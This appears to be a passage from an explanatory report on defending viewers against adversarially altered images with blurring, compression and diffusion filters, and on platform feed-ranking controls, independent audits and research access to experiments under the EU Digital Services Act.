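Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of itself and its neighbours. Suppose a perturbation changes a row of pixels by +4, −4, +4 and −4 brightness levels. Averaging each pixel with the one on either side reduces a change of 4 to about 1.3, because the neighbouring changes partly cancel. But if the perturbation brightens a whole patch by 4 levels, the average inside the patch also rises by 4, so the blur removes almost none of it.

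JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and describes each one as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, usually rounding the fine ones most heavily. If it rounds to the nearest multiple of 20, a perturbation that adds 6 to a pattern disappears when the photograph contains none of that pattern. If the photograph contains 8, the new total of 14 rounds up to 20, whereas 8 would have rounded down to 0, so compression turns a change of 6 into a change of 20.

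A third method uses a diffusion model to add noise to the picture and draw it again. This can remove fine perturbations more thoroughly, but the model has to invent the detail it replaces, so it might redraw a road sign incorrectly or smooth away a small fracture in an X-ray.

These filters work best against the perturbations that affect people least. Prince and colleagues found that a standard network mostly altered fine texture, which had a weak effect on neurons, while the robust network strengthened whole contours. Blurring a photograph enough to erase a contour would also spoil it.

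A designer who knows which filter people use can also plan for it. If g is the filter, the designer searches for the picture that scores highest after filtering:

x* = arg max S(f(g(x))), with x in C

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used this kind of approach to break several defences that had seemed to protect image-recognition networks. Choosing the filter at random makes the search harder, but the designer can optimize for the average result over many filters.

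No filter of this kind can remove content that persuades through what viewers plainly see. A frightened child still looks frightened after compression, and a filter has to leave a slogan legible. The chocolate advertisement contains no hidden pattern to erase, because the company chose it from thousands of ordinary-looking versions.

Filters would also damage film grain, fine brushwork and other deliberate artistic details. It makes sense to let viewers choose whether to turn them on, and to keep them off medical images. Researchers could test whether the filters help by showing people altered photographs with and without them, then comparing what people reported seeing and how natural the pictures looked.

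### Giving users control over ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer a way of ranking content that doesn't rely on profiling. This option stops a platform from using a person's past behavior to decide what to show next, but it doesn't undo choices the person has already made. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched the algorithm off probably kept seeing activists they had followed because of it.

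An on-off choice also leaves out people who want a personalized feed that isn't designed to keep them watching as long as possible. Piccardi's team used a browser extension to rerank posts on X, which shows that software from outside the company can change the order of a feed. A user could set such a tool to show less hostility or to end the feed after 30 minutes.

Platforms can object that outside tools might leak private data or worsen the service. Those are good reasons to check the tools and limit what they can record. There is less evidence that people would use them. A person who chooses a ranking tool also has to trust whoever wrote it, so what it is designed to optimize should be open to inspection.

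### Audits and access to experiments

Some harm will appear only after millions of people have used a system. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to users, pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data for studying those risks. The results of a platform's own experiments are often the most useful data, because comparing randomly chosen groups can show what a change in the feed caused.

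Outside researchers struggle to produce such evidence. The larger effects in Facebook's 2012 experiment on emotional posts were about 0.02 standard deviations. To detect an effect of that size reliably, a simple experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group, a number a platform can find in minutes.

Each platform could keep a small random group of users on a feed that doesn't optimize for watch time. On a platform with 50 million European users, 1% would be 500,000 people. Independent researchers could invite samples from both groups to answer questions about their mood, their beliefs and whether they regretted the time they spent. Click records don't measure these things, and a company that optimizes only for clicks has little reason to ask users about them.

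Companies worry about trade secrets and users' privacy. Researchers can work with anonymized results on the company's own secure computers, and an auditor can report that the ranking code increases regret without publishing it. A harder problem is that the platform pays the auditor and decides which experiments to run. Letting a regulator choose the auditor and request particular experiments would reduce that conflict of interest. Users should also be told about the experiments and be able to leave them, which Facebook didn't arrange for its 2012 experiment.
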